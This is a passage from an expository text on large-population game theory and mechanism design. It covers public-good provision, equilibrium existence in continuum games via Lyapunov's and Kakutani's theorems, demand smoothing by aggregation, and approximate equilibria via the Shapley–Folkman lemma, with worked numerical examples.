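Owners of an American oil field waste less oil if they agree to run it as a single unit, which is called unitization. Oil production in the United States began in 1859, yet as late as 1975 as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not completely unitized, although it was generally agreed that unitization was efficient. Case studies by the economist Gary Libecap found that both the number of owners and the uncertainty about their costs and benefits slowed such reforms. That fits the theory, but it does not separate the effect of lost influence from the ordinary difficulty of negotiating with many people.

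Mailath and Postlewaite's result depends on values being independent. If one person's value carries information about the others' values, a planner can offer bets on what the others will report, chosen so that each person prefers the bet meant for her true value. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that such bets can extract private information at almost no cost, even when the correlation is slight. But the planner must know exactly what a person with each possible value believes about everyone else. Lehrer and Neeman argue that it is unrealistic to assume this knowledge in large groups, and that an anonymous procedure can use only the link between one person and the whole group, a link that weakens as the group grows.

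### What lost influence makes possible

The same loss of influence helps a planner when people can't refuse to pay. A person who can't affect the outcome gains nothing by misreporting, so the planner doesn't have to reward anyone for being honest. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) shows how the cost of inducing honesty disappears as the population grows.

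He starts from the Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes it optimal for people to report their true values whatever the others do. The project goes ahead if the reported values add up to more than its cost, which everyone shares equally. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays an amount equal to the others' loss from the change. Suppose three people value a project at 5, 1 and 1, and it costs 6. The values total 7, so it goes ahead and each person pays 2. The project would not have gone ahead without the first person's high value, and the other two together lose 2, so she pays an extra 2. She still gains 1, and understating her value could only make her lose that gain.

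The three have now paid 8 for a project that costs 6. Returning the surplus to them would change their incentives, so efficiency here requires an unbalanced budget. Hellwig proves that with more than two people, no anonymous mechanism can avoid this problem if it must work for every distribution of values that fits his model. But a surplus arises only if someone is pivotal, which requires that one person's value differ from the cost per head by more than the total value differs from the total cost. In the example, these differences are 3 and 1. One person's difference is bounded, but in a large population the total value is unlikely to be within any fixed distance of the total cost. The total surplus therefore converges to zero in probability.

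If people's values were independent, a planner with a large population would hardly need to ask about them, because the average would almost certainly be close to its expected value. Hellwig therefore adds a macro shock that shifts everyone's values together and that the planner can't see. For instance, the prospect of worse floods would make a dam more valuable to a whole region. The planner now needs people's reports to learn the average.

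In the continuum limit, a simple rule is enough. The project goes ahead if the average reported value exceeds the cost per head, and everyone pays an equal share. No single report changes the average, so honesty is a best response whatever people believe about the others. If everyone is honest, the decision is efficient, and the equal shares balance the budget. But every other report is also a best response, so people have no positive reason to be honest. The best argument for expecting honesty is that the rule is the limit of Clarke–Groves mechanisms for large finite populations, in which honesty still has a slight advantage.

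The more important of the two constraints that Hellwig's result drops is voluntary participation. In the village where the project costs 2 per head, everyone has to pay 2, including those to whom it is worth only 1, so the rule works like a tax. If people could refuse after learning their own values, an efficient decision would need outside money. In a very large village, each person would pay at most 1, so outside money would have to cover about half the cost. Mailath and Postlewaite's pessimistic result and Hellwig's optimistic one both follow from vanishing influence, and differ mainly in whether people can refuse to pay.

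Hellwig also drops the other constraint, protection against coalitions. Even in a continuum, a group of positive size can move the average. Suppose that 65% of the villagers value the project at 1 and the rest at 5. The average is 2.4, so the project goes ahead and the majority lose 1 each. If they all agree to report 0 instead, the average falls to 1.75, the project fails, and they avoid the loss.

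## What changes when each player has measure zero?

A large group of villagers can move the average even in a continuum, but a single villager cannot, and this changes the choice each player faces. In a game with n players, let a player's payoff be u(a, s), where a is the player's own action and s is the mean of all n actions, including a. If the other players' mean is m, then

s = m + (a − m)/n.

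In a game with n players, a player's action affects their payoff directly and also through the aggregate s, which it moves by an amount of order 1/n. In a continuum game only the direct effect remains, so the player compares the payoffs u(a, τ) of different actions a at a fixed aggregate τ.

Suppose bridge A takes 10 + 20x minutes when a share x of commuters uses it, and bridge B, on a longer route, takes 15 + 20(1 − x). If there are two commuters and each takes a different bridge, the one on A needs 20 minutes and the one on B needs 25. The slower commuter does not switch, because the trip would take 30 minutes with both of them on A. With n commuters, one who moves to A adds 20/n minutes to A's time, so a commuter on B switches only if A is faster by more than that. The times can therefore differ by up to 10 minutes with two commuters without anyone on B switching, but by only 1.2 seconds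 with a thousand. In a continuum this gap is zero, so the two times must be equal in equilibrium, which happens when 62.5% of commuters take A and everyone needs 22.5 minutes.

In *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, Milchtaich (2000) studied games in which each player's payoff from an action falls as more people choose it. The finite versions often have several equilibria, because a player's own effect on crowding can make a switch unprofitable. He proved that in the continuum versions, the share of players choosing each action is the same in every equilibrium.

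In a continuum, all players also respond to the same aggregate. With ten commuters, five on each bridge, a commuter on A sees four of the other nine on A, while a commuter on B sees five. Carmona and Podczeck (2021), in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, point out that in a continuum, leaving out one player's action does not change the distribution of actions. To prove that an equilibrium exists, we can then look for a single distribution, which for two bridges is a single number, instead of tracking a slightly different one for each player.

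### The well in a continuum

Now let the villagers who want a well fill the interval [0, 1]. The well costs c per head, each villager values it at 4, and nobody gets a refund. Let s be the mean gift. A villager who gives a ends up with 4 − a if s is at least c and with −a otherwise. Her gift costs her a and does not change s, so her best response is to give nothing, whatever s is. This best response is constant and therefore continuous, whereas in every finite village it jumps between 0 and 4.

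In the only equilibrium, almost everyone gives nothing, so s is 0 and the village gets no well, even if the well costs 2 per head and is worth twice that. The finite village's equilibrium in which everyone gives exactly 2 disappears, because the mean now stays at 2 when one villager keeps her 2.

Each villager's payoff still jumps by 4 when s crosses c. But the jump adds the same amount to the payoff of every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. In a continuum game, adding any function of the aggregate alone to a player's payoff, however discontinuous, doesn't change her best response.

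A refund changes this, because a pledge then costs something only if the village reaches its target. When s is below c, every pledge from 0 to 4 is a best response, and when s is at least c, only 0 is. A pledge of 4 is therefore optimal at every s below c but not at c, so the best response no longer has a closed graph. The refund thus makes the best response violate Kakutani's conditions in a continuum, although it makes the best response satisfy them in a finite village. The game still has equilibria, since any pledges with a mean below c form one, but the villagers don't get a well in any of them.

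### When no choice matters

A player who cannot influence the aggregate may also have no reason to prefer any action. *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games* (Barlo and Carmona, 2011) gives an example in which each player chooses 0 or 1 and everyone's payoff is the average choice. With n players, choosing 1 instead of 0 raises a player's own payoff by 1/n, so everyone chooses 1. In a continuum, no single player's choice affects the average, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which everyone chooses 0.

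The same happens in an election where parties win seats in proportion to their votes and each voter's payoff depends only on the seats. With a continuum of voters, every pattern of votes is an equilibrium, even one where nobody votes or where far-left and far-right supporters vote for each other's parties.

Barlo and Carmona's remedy is to let each player imagine having a small weight ε, with everyone else sharing the remaining 1 − ε, and then to let ε go to zero. They call the limits of the equilibria of these games strategic equilibria. If nobody abstains, a voter who chooses her favourite party over another expects to gain ε times the difference in how much she values the two, which stays positive as ε shrinks. In the limit, almost everyone votes for their favourite, provided at least two parties are the favourites of groups of positive size.

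The remedy is less effective in the well example. Suppose the well costs 2 per head and everyone else gives 2. A villager who imagines she has weight ε then believes the mean will fall short unless she also gives 2. This is true for every ε, so the profile in which everyone gives 2 remains in the limit as ε goes to zero, although it is not an equilibrium of the continuum game. Barlo and Carmona prove that every strategic equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but only under standard assumptions that include continuous payoffs.

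### Schmeidler's model

In Schmeidler's 1973 model, the players are the points of [0, 1], with length as the measure, and all have the same finite set of actions. A strategy profile is a measurable function x that assigns each player t a lottery x(t) over the actions. Player t's payoff from an action depends on that action and on x, and the payoff from a lottery is the expected payoff. The profile is an equilibrium if, for almost every t, the lottery x(t) uses only actions that are best for t given x.

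Schmeidler made two assumptions about payoffs:

- For any profile and any two actions, the set of players who prefer one action to the other is measurable.
- Each player's payoffs are weakly continuous in the profile. Profiles converge weakly to x if the average lottery in every measurable group of players converges to that group's average under x.

If we cut the interval into equal stripes and players in alternate stripes show heads and tails, the share of heads in any fixed group approaches one half as the stripes get thinner. These profiles therefore converge weakly to the one in which everyone tosses a fair coin, and weak continuity requires payoffs to converge to those from the coin-tossing profile.

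Schmeidler proved that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists under these assumptions. The proof applies an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to the set of all profiles. This set has to include lotteries because pure profiles can converge to one that is not pure, as in the stripes example.

To get an equilibrium in pure strategies, Schmeidler also assumed that payoffs depend on the profile only through the share of the population that takes each action. Given a mixed equilibrium, a theorem of Aumann's on averages over a continuum lets us assign each player one of the actions in his or her lottery without changing these shares. Since the shares determine the payoffs, every player is still choosing a best response.

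A pure equilibrium may not exist if payoffs depend on more than the average action of all players. Suppose the players stand in line and each wants to do the opposite of the majority of those in front. Let F(t) be the measure of players in front of t who show heads, minus the measure of those who show tails. F starts at zero and changes continuously. It can't become positive, because wherever it is positive the players prefer tails, which pushes it down. For the same reason it can't become negative. So F is zero everywhere, and heads and tails are equally common in every stretch of the line. This is impossible if each player simply chooses heads or tails, and in the only equilibrium almost everyone tosses a fair coin. The payoffs in this game depend on the average behaviour of infinitely many groups, since each place in line has a different group in front of it. Schmeidler's pure-strategy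 theorem still holds if payoffs depend on the averages of finitely many groups, such as the districts of a city.

That extension makes Nash's theorem a corollary. Matching pennies becomes a continuum game if half the interval consists of Anns and the other half of Bobs. Each Ann wants to match as many Bobs as possible, and each Bob wants to differ from as many Anns as possible. In a pure equilibrium, half of the Anns and half of the Bobs show heads, and these shares are the probabilities in Nash's equilibrium. The same construction works for any finite game. It requires each Ann's payoff to depend on her own coin. If the Anns' payoffs depended only on their average choice, no Ann could affect her payoff, and, as Barlo and Carmona note, every profile would be an equilibrium.

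Pure equilibria also avoid a problem with randomising. In Schmeidler's model, the share of heads is the average of the players' probabilities. But if a continuum of players tossed independent coins, the set of players showing heads might not be measurable, which would leave its share undefined. *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers* (1998) discusses a finding by the economist Mário Páscoa that the law of large numbers fails in this setting, so that Schmeidler's mixed equilibria may differ from those of a game with independent lotteries.

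### What must still be continuous

Existence proofs for anonymous continuum games use the continuity of each action's payoff in the distribution τ in only one step. That step shows that if an action is a player's best response at distributions τ₁, τ₂, … that converge to τ, it is also a best response at τ. It only requires the differences between the payoffs of different actions to vary continuously with τ, which is why it works for the well without a refund but fails for the well with one.

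In an atomless population, no single player can make payoffs jump, but the population together still can. Suppose a council closes a shortcut whenever at least half of the drivers head for it. For every driver, the shortcut saves 5 minutes when it is open and adds 5 when it is closed. All drivers want to head for it if fewer than half do, and none want to otherwise, so the continuum game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

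With ten drivers, the game has an equilibrium in which four take the shortcut and the other six stay away because a fifth would close it. This equilibrium depends on a single driver being able to close the shortcut, so it disappears with a continuum of drivers. If the time saved by taking the shortcut instead falls continuously from 5 minutes to −5 as the share of drivers using it rises from 49% to 51%, the continuum game has an equilibrium in which half of the drivers take it.

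### Equilibrium without named players

Schmeidler's requirement that profiles be measurable restricts behaviour more than it may seem to. By Nikolai Lusin's theorem, a measurable profile is continuous when restricted to all but an arbitrarily small set of players. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recall Pradeep Dubey and Shapley's objection that players with nearby labels then tend to act alike, although they are supposed to decide independently.

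Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) reformulates the model without individual players. A type is a payoff function, and the game consists of a set of actions and a distribution of types. An equilibrium is a joint distribution of types and actions in which the share of each type matches the game's, and all the weight lies on pairs where the action is a best response for the type, given the overall distribution of actions.

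For example, suppose that each of two bridges, A and B, takes 10 + 20y minutes to cross when a share y of commuters uses it. Suppose also that 60% of commuters care only about time, while the other 40% like the view from B enough to accept 4 extra minutes. The following joint distribution is an equilibrium.

| Type | On bridge A | On bridge B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
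| Likes the view from B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both bridges take 20 minutes, so the first type is indifferent and the second prefers B.

Mas-Colell proved that such an equilibrium exists whenever the set of actions is a compact metric space, such as a finite set or a closed interval, and payoffs are continuous. His assumptions are weaker than those of the existence theorems for named players on [0, 1], and the proof is easier. Any mixture of two joint distributions that satisfy the conditions for a best response also satisfies them, so the set of these distributions is convex. Players don't have to randomise, because different members of one type can take different actions.

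However, the equilibrium gives only the fraction of each type that takes each action, not what any particular player does. In the bridge example, it is easy to assign an action to each player. If the players from 0 to 0.6 care only about time, those from 0 to 0.5 can take A and everyone else B. Carmona (2005), in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, proved that such an assignment always exists when the types can be listed in a sequence.

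An equilibrium joint distribution of types and actions may not translate into strategies for individual players when every player has a different type. Suppose that all commuters dislike delay, but each to a different degree. When both bridges are equally fast, everyone is indifferent, so a joint distribution that sends half of each type over A is an equilibrium. No assignment of commuters to bridges can produce it, because each type has only one member. Sending the players from 0 to 0.5 over A and the rest over B produces the same traffic, but a different joint distribution. Carmona proved that assigning actions to individual players can always reproduce the distribution of actions if the actions can be listed in a sequence. When neither the types nor the actions can be listed, an equilibrium distribution may exist even though no equilibrium in individual players' strategies does.

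According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Mas-Colell's approach still doesn't resolve Shapley's objection about measurability. They instead give every set of players a size, using a measure that is only finitely additive. Nash equilibria may then fail to exist, but they prove that an approximate equilibrium exists for every ε > 0.

### Why not simply many players?

Aumann rejected finite models of perfect competition because every trader in them has some influence. An infinite sequence of traders doesn't work either if they all count equally. If each has the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each has weight zero, the total under an ordinary measure is zero. The points of an interval can't be listed in a sequence, so the interval can have length 1 although each point has length 0.

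Aumann saw the continuum as an economic idea and not just a convenience, because his main theorem is false for any finite number of traders. The theorem says that in a continuum, the core, which is the set of allocations that no group can improve on by trading only among its own members, coincides with the allocations that competitive prices produce. Economists had long conjectured that the core shrinks to these competitive allocations as the number of traders grows, but this was hard to state precisely because each added trader changes the space in which allocations lie. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf solved the problem by assuming a fixed number of types with many identical traders of each, whereas in a continuum all traders can be different.

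No real population is infinite, and Carmona and Podczeck call the assumption of a continuum of players tractable but unrealistic. Aumann defended it by arguing that a continuum of traders is no stranger than a continuum of prices, strategies or particles in a fluid. He conceded that a shopping centre doesn't look continuous, but argued that to an official in Washington who works with totals for regions and industries, a single consumer is as anonymous as a molecule is to a physicist. How good the idealisation is depends on how close its equilibria are to those of large finite games.

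A trader of measure zero can also still have influence. Aumann saw no need for a continuum of commodities in his theorem, since it holds for any number of them. Ostroy and Zame (1994), in *Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition*, built a model with a continuum of both traders and differentiated commodities, in which competition is imperfect even though there are equilibria with competitive prices. They distinguish an atomless population from thick markets, in which many people trade the same good or close substitutes. A painter may be a negligible part of the whole economy and still matter a great deal to the few people who want her paintings.

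## Why does averaging over many players smooth out individual jumps?

A player with no influence on the aggregate can still have a best response that jumps, as in the example of commuters choosing between two bridges. But the average choice of a continuum of players can change without gaps even if each player's choice jumps, because indifferent players can divide between two actions in any proportion and players with different tastes switch at different points.

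### Matching pennies between two populations

Suppose we replace Ann and Bob in matching pennies with populations A and B of n players each, where n is odd. Everyone chooses heads (H) or tails (T). Let a be the share of A that chooses H, and b the share of B that does. An A player gains 2b − 1 by choosing H instead of T, so A players want to match the majority in B. A B player gains 1 − 2a from the same switch, so B players want to do the opposite of the majority in A.

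This game has no pure equilibrium. Since n is odd, b is either above or below 1/2. If it is above, every A player's best response is H, so a must be 1. Then every B player's best response is T, so b must be 0, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming b is below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The argument holds for every odd n, so adding players does not by itself restore a pure equilibrium.

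Even when no pure equilibrium exists, having many players makes the gains from switching small. Suppose n is 1,001 and 501 players in each population choose H. The A players on T would each gain 1/1,001 by switching, as would the B players on H, and nobody else would gain anything. A mixed equilibrium needs very little randomising, since 2,000 of the 2,002 players can choose a definite action. If 500 players in each population choose H, 500 choose T and one tosses a fair coin, the expected share choosing H is exactly 1/2 in each population and nobody can gain by switching.

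A game with an even number of players can also lack a pure equilibrium. In the game above, an even n would let each population split exactly in half, which would be a pure equilibrium, but an example by Carmona and Podczeck has none at any even size from four up. It has a single population of N players. Half are conformists, who want to act like the majority of the others, and half are contrarians, who want to do the opposite. In equilibrium, two conformists can't choose differently, because the one on T sees one more H among the others than the one on H does, and so has more reason to choose H. The conformists must therefore all choose the same action, say T. Every contrarian then sees a majority on T and chooses H. But now each conformist sees N/2 players on H among N − 1 others, which is a majority, and wants to switch. The gain is only 1/(2(N − 1)), or about 0.0005 with a thousand players,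 but it is never zero. Small enough changes in the payoffs don't create a pure equilibrium either, because for a given number of players the set of games with a pure equilibrium is closed.

Now let A and B each be a continuum. The aggregate response of A, the share choosing H when everyone in A plays a best response, is 0 for b below 1/2 and 1 for b above it. At b = 1/2 all A players are indifferent, so any share s from 0 to 1 is possible, with the players from 0 to s choosing H and the rest T. With n players, the only possible shares at b = 1/2 are 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, which exclude 1/2 if n is odd. A continuum has no such gaps, so a = b = 1/2 is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

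### The integral of best responses

The same idea gives an existence proof for games with any finite number of actions. We can write each action as a list with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere, so that the average of everyone's actions is the list of shares s. If B(t, s) is player t's set of best responses to s, the aggregate response R(s) is the set of all averages ∫f(t)dt, where f is a measurable profile that gives each player t an action in B(t, s). This set is called the integral of a correspondence, and the standard reference is Aumann's *Integrals of set-valued functions* (1965).

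Kakutani's theorem applies to R if its values are non-empty and convex and its graph is closed. Non-emptiness requires only that the players can choose their best responses measurably, for example by breaking every tie in favour of the action listed first. Convexity and the closed graph are harder to prove.

**Convexity.** Suppose f and g are two profiles of best responses to s, with averages x and y. To produce an average a quarter of the way from y to x, we could have a quarter of the players follow f and the rest follow g. But an arbitrary quarter may be unrepresentative of the population, so we need a set C of players whose choices add up to a quarter of the population's total both under f and under g.

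Such a set exists by a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940. If m atomless measures assign a list of m numbers to every set of players, the possible lists form a closed, bounded and convex region. The empty set's list is all zeros, so by convexity the region also contains one quarter of the whole population's list, and some set C has that list. Letting C follow f and everyone else follow g gives the average x/4 + 3y/4. Hans Richter stated the general result in 1963 that the integral of any correspondence over an atomless space is convex, even if none of the correspondence's values is.

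The theorem is obvious for one measure, because the length of the interval of players from 0 to u grows continuously with u, but it is less obvious for two. Suppose we want a group that makes up half the population and earns half the income. The players from u to u + 1/2 are half the population for every u from 0 to 1/2. The groups at u = 0 and u = 1/2 together earn all the income, so if one earns more than half, the other earns less. The group's share of income changes continuously as u moves from 0 to 1/2, so it is exactly half for some u.

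For any number of measures there is a short proof that Joram Lindenstrauss found in 1966, and *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) sets it out:

1. Give every player the weight 1/4, and consider all the ways of giving players weights between 0 and 1 that produce the same m totals. These weightings form a compact convex set, so at least one of them is extreme, meaning that it is not the midpoint of two others.
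2. Suppose the extreme weighting lies strictly between 0 and 1 on a set of positive size. Because there are no atoms, we can cut this set into m + 1 pieces of positive size.
3. Adjust the weight on each piece by a small constant amount. There are m + 1 amounts to choose and only m totals to preserve, so some adjustment other than zero leaves every total unchanged.
4. The opposite adjustment also preserves the totals, so the weighting is the midpoint of two others, which contradicts the choice of an extreme one. The weights must therefore be 0 or 1 for almost every player, and the players with weight 1 form the set C.

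If we read the weights as probabilities of choosing H, this proof also turns a mixed profile into a pure one with the same totals. Arieh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz found a general version of this purification in the early 1950s, and *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges* (2011) connects their result to Lyapunov's theorem.

Step 2 would fail if the population included an atom, meaning a single player who controls a positive share of it. If one company chooses a bridge for 60% of all commuters and the other 40% choose for themselves, the share on a given bridge can be anything from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 1, but nothing in between.

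If a game has finitely many actions and every player counts equally, we don't need the full strength of Lyapunov's theorem, because we can group players by their sets of best responses and split each group in any proportions. The theorem becomes essential when players contribute different things to the aggregate, as traders do in a market where each chooses among different bundles of goods.

To show that R has a closed graph, suppose that the shares s₁, s₂, … converge to s, and that averages xₖ in R(sₖ) converge to x. We need to show that x is in R(s). If payoffs are continuous in the shares, an action that is strictly worse than another for player t at s is also strictly worse at sₖ once k is large enough. From then on, all of t's best responses to sₖ are also best responses to s. How large k must be varies by player, but the fraction of players for whom it is not yet large enough shrinks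 to zero as k grows. So the profile with average xₖ differs from a profile of best responses to s only on a vanishing fraction of players. The distance from xₖ to R(s) therefore shrinks to zero, and since R(s) is closed, it contains x.

With infinitely many actions the proof is harder, because individual choices need not converge even when their average does. Aumann (1976), in *An Elementary Proof That Integration Preserves Uppersemicontinuity*, solved this by induction on the number of dimensions. Suppose the limit of the averages lay outside the integral of the players' own limit points. That integral is convex, so a plane could separate the two, possibly touching them. Measured perpendicular to the plane, almost every player's choices would then have to converge to that player's lowest limit value, because otherwise the average would stay too high. The same argument then applies to the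 remaining dimensions. Aumann described this result as the deepest lemma in the existence proof for competitive equilibrium in a continuum of traders. Yannelis (1990), in *On the Upper and Lower Semicontinuity of the Aumann Integral*, extended it to choices in infinite-dimensional spaces.

By Kakutani's theorem, some s* belongs to R(s*). By the definition of R, there is then a profile f in which every player t chooses an action in B(t, s*) and the average is s*. This profile is a pure equilibrium. *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Rath, 1992) uses this argument and extends the result from finite sets of actions to closed and bounded sets in a Euclidean space. Schmeidler had earlier found a mixed equilibrium and then purified it.

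For two populations, the map takes a pair of shares (a, b) to the pair of aggregate responses, and the proof is otherwise the same. Khan, Rath and colleagues note in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* that later work extends the proof from finitely many groups to an infinite list of them. *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (2025) covers games in which payoffs depend on how actions are paired with personal traits. Its proof, like Mas-Colell's, starts from a joint distribution, and then finds a profile that produces it. Such a profile does not always exist on the ordinary interval.

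### Why a filled gap may not be enough

At b = 1/2, the aggregate response of A in the two-population game is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The equilibrium requires exactly half of A to choose H, but the A players have no more reason to split evenly than Ann had to choose a probability of one half. If 70% chose H, every A player would still be choosing a best response to b = 1/2, but the B players would all want T.

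Dierker, Dierker and Trockel (1980) raised this objection for markets in *Smoothing Demand by Aggregation with Respect to Wealth*. If demand at the equilibrium price can be any amount in a wide range, the price alone gives consumers no reason to buy exactly what the sellers offer. Andreu Mas-Colell had made the same point in 1977, in a passage that Carmona and Podczeck quote, writing that besides the price one needs "a possibly very careful specification of each consumer's commodity bundles". Market equilibrium is appealing because it doesn't need a central planner to supply such a specification.

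### Spreading the switching points

Differences in taste remove most of this indeterminacy. Suppose that an A player gains 2b − 1 + ε by choosing H over T, where ε is the player's own liking for H and is uniformly distributed between −d and d across the population. A player chooses H if ε is above 1 − 2b. The share of A that does so is therefore

1/2 + (2b − 1)/(2d),

or 0 or 1 when this formula gives a number outside that range. It is a continuous function of b, and where it rises its slope is 1/d. The slope measures how many players are close to indifference. When b rises by a small amount δ, the cutoff for ε falls by 2δ. The density of ε is 1/(2d), so a fraction 2δ × 1/(2d) = δ/d of the players switches from T to H.

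| Spread of tastes, d | Values of b over which A's share rises from 0 to 1 | Slope | A's share at b = 0.501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical tastes) | jump at 0.5 | none | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.501 |

If the B players' tastes vary in the same way, a = b = 1/2 is the only equilibrium. If b were above 1/2, more than half of A would choose H, so less than half of B would, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out b below 1/2. In equilibrium, A players with a positive ε choose H and those with a negative ε choose T. Only players whose ε is exactly zero are indifferent, and they form a null set, so the even split doesn't require assigning actions to indifferent players.

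The formula has the same form as the one for Ann's private taste in Harsanyi's version of matching pennies. In that game it gave Bob's estimate of what one player would do, but here it gives the actual share of a population, even if everyone knows everyone else's taste.

A continuum of players does not guarantee that the aggregate response is a continuous function, because the distribution of tastes must also have no atoms. If a fifth of the A players have ε = 0, they all become indifferent at b = 1/2, and the aggregate response has a vertical segment of height 0.2 there, even though each of those players has measure zero. An equilibrium still exists in this case, because averaging fills in the vertical segment.

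Continuity isn't always enough. Dierker and colleagues point out that a continuous function can be so steep that it is hard to distinguish from a correspondence. With d = 0.001, a change in b of 0.0001 moves a tenth of the A players. A market this sensitive could end up far from equilibrium after a tiny change in price, so Dierker and colleagues wanted a demand function whose slope stays bounded near equilibrium prices.

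### Demand curves from indivisible choices

Economists worked out the conditions for this kind of smoothing mostly in the theory of demand. A consumer's demand can jump because some goods come only in whole units, or because the consumer prefers either of two bundles to a mix of the two.

Suppose every household prefers a house to a flat. A flat costs 100, a house costs p, and households' wealth is uniformly distributed between 100 and 300. Each household jumps from a flat to a house as soon as p falls to its wealth. For prices between 100 and 300, the share of households that buy a house is (300 − p)/200. At a price of 200, half the households buy a house. If the price rises by 1, the 0.5% of households that could only just afford a house move to flats. The slope of the demand curve depends only on how many such households there are. Below 100 every household buys a house, so the curve has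 a kink at the price where houses and flats cost the same.

Dierker and colleagues explained their method using an example of this form, with two indivisible bundles. The method starts with consumers who share the same preferences but differ in wealth. They proved that, under some technical conditions on the preferences, these consumers' mean demand is continuously differentiable in prices, except on a closed null set. The most important exceptions are prices at which three or more bundles tie for best, and prices at which two bundles tie and an extra unit of money is equally valuable with both. In the second case, the wealth at which a consumer switches is very sensitive to prices, because additional wealth does little to break the tie.

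Each set of preferences has its own exceptional prices. If preferences are dispersed too, only a negligible group of consumers should have a kink at any given price, and the kinks should disappear from total demand. The three economists took up this step in their 1984 paper *Price-dispersed preferences and C1 mean demand*, where "C1" means continuously differentiable.

Dieter Sondermann's *Smoothing demand by aggregation* (1975) opened this line of research by giving conditions for mean demand to be a continuous function. A year later he identified the main obstacle to differentiability. At any given price, the consumers about to jump form a null set, so they do not affect the level of mean demand, but they do affect its derivative. In 1980 Werner Hildenbrand proved that mean demand is unique at each price for suitably dispersed families of preferences.

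These results depend on what "dispersed" means, which is harder to define for preferences than for wealth. Wealth is a number, so its distribution can have a density. Preferences have no equally natural measure, and Sondermann had to assume that they form a smooth space. Beth Allen avoided this assumption in *A non-parametric approach to smoothing by aggregation over preferences* (1982) with a condition on the directions in which consumers' indifference surfaces face. If consumers' preferences are convex, this condition makes mean demand continuous whatever goods they start with. Without convexity, it ensures only that almost every consumer has finitely many best bundles at any price, and continuity needs a stronger condition that also involves utility functions.

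A simple inequality covers cases in which people differ only by a shift. Suppose that a person with characteristic t responds to x with f(x + t), where the function f may jump but never exceeds M in absolute value. If t has a smooth density h, the average response F satisfies

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ M × |x − x′| × ∫|h′(t)|dt.

Giraud and Quah, in *Heterotic Models of Aggregate Demand*, prove this for any number of dimensions and credit the idea to Jean-Michel Grandmont. Moving x has the same effect on the average as sliding the density the other way, so the average changes only as much as the density differs from a shifted copy of itself. For a density with a single peak, the integral of its absolute slope is twice the height of the peak. In a choice between two actions labelled 1/2 and −1/2, the largest absolute value of an action, M, is 1/2. The bound on the slope of the average, M times the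 integral, is then the height of the peak, which is the greatest density of marginal players.

If the density is very flat, the average hardly responds to x. In the two-population game with d = 10, A's share on H stays between 0.45 and 0.55 whatever B does. Grandmont showed in 1992 that a market with enough variety of this kind spends a nearly constant fraction of its income on each good, even if individual consumers respond sharply to prices. Giraud and Quah note that this can happen either because only a few consumers respond strongly at each price or because many do but in opposite directions. In the two-population game the responses don't cancel, since every A player who switches when b rises switches to H. The average response is gradual only because the players switch at different values of b.

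### The same averaging with finitely many players

Lyapunov's theorem has a finite counterpart, which Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved and Ross Starr first published in 1969, in a study of markets where consumers' preferences are not convex. Suppose we have n closed and bounded sets in a space of q dimensions, and we form every possible sum of one point from each set. The set of these sums is generally not convex. But any point in its convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains it, can be written as a sum in which at most q terms come from the convex hulls of their sets and the rest come from the original sets.

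When each player chooses between 0 and 1, q is 1, so at most one player has to choose something in between, namely the single coin-tosser in each population of 1,001. We can replace the exceptional terms with points from the original sets and move the sum by at most √q times the diameter of the largest set. This bound does not grow with n, so the average, which is the sum divided by n, moves by at most an amount of order 1/n.

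Liu, Oudjane and Wan (2022), in *Approximate Nash equilibria in large non-convex aggregative games*, use this to find approximate equilibria in pure strategies. Each player has a cost that depends on the player's own action and on an average of everyone's actions, where players may have different weights. The players' sets of actions need not be convex, and their costs may even jump in their own actions, as long as the cost at a jump is the lower value. Costs do have to be continuous in the aggregate: if the aggregate moves by δ, a cost changes by at most Lδ^γ, where L and γ are positive constants. Their proof has four steps:

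1. Let players choose blends of their actions as well, and charge them the cheapest weighted average of costs that produces the blend. This convex game has an exact equilibrium by a version of Kakutani's argument.
2. Each player's equilibrium choice is a blend of actions that are all best responses in the original game.
3. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, we can give every player one of these actions and change the total by at most √q × MΔ, where Δ is the diameter of the largest set of actions and M is the greatest weight any player has in the total.
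4. The aggregate that a player faces therefore moves by at most (√q + 1)MΔ/n, where the extra 1 comes from the player's own change. This affects both the cost of the chosen action and the cost of any alternative, which doubles the error.

The result is a pure profile in which nobody can gain more than

ε = 2L((√q + 1)MΔ/n)^γ.

In the two-population game, q is 2 because payoffs depend on both a and b. If A players get b for choosing H and 1 − b for choosing T, and B players get the reverse, the formula gives an error of about 4.8 divided by the size of each population. With 1,001 players in each, that is 0.0048, while the profile with 501 players on H in each population has an error of 0.001. So the bound is a few times too large here but shrinks at the right rate. The bound grows slowly with q, the number of figures that make up the aggregate. Raising q from 1 to 100 raises √q + 1 from 2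 to 11, so if γ is 1, the population must be 5.5 times as large for the same accuracy.

Step 3 assigns actions deliberately. If players instead picked their actions at random, using the weights in their own blends as probabilities, the total would typically miss its target by an amount of order √n. For γ up to 1, Liu and colleagues get the same bound for this case as before, but with √n in place of √q. With 10,000 players, one aggregate figure and γ = 1, the error bound is about 50 times as large. Randomising is more practical, though, because each player can do it alone, while finding the best assignment is in general a hard computational problem.

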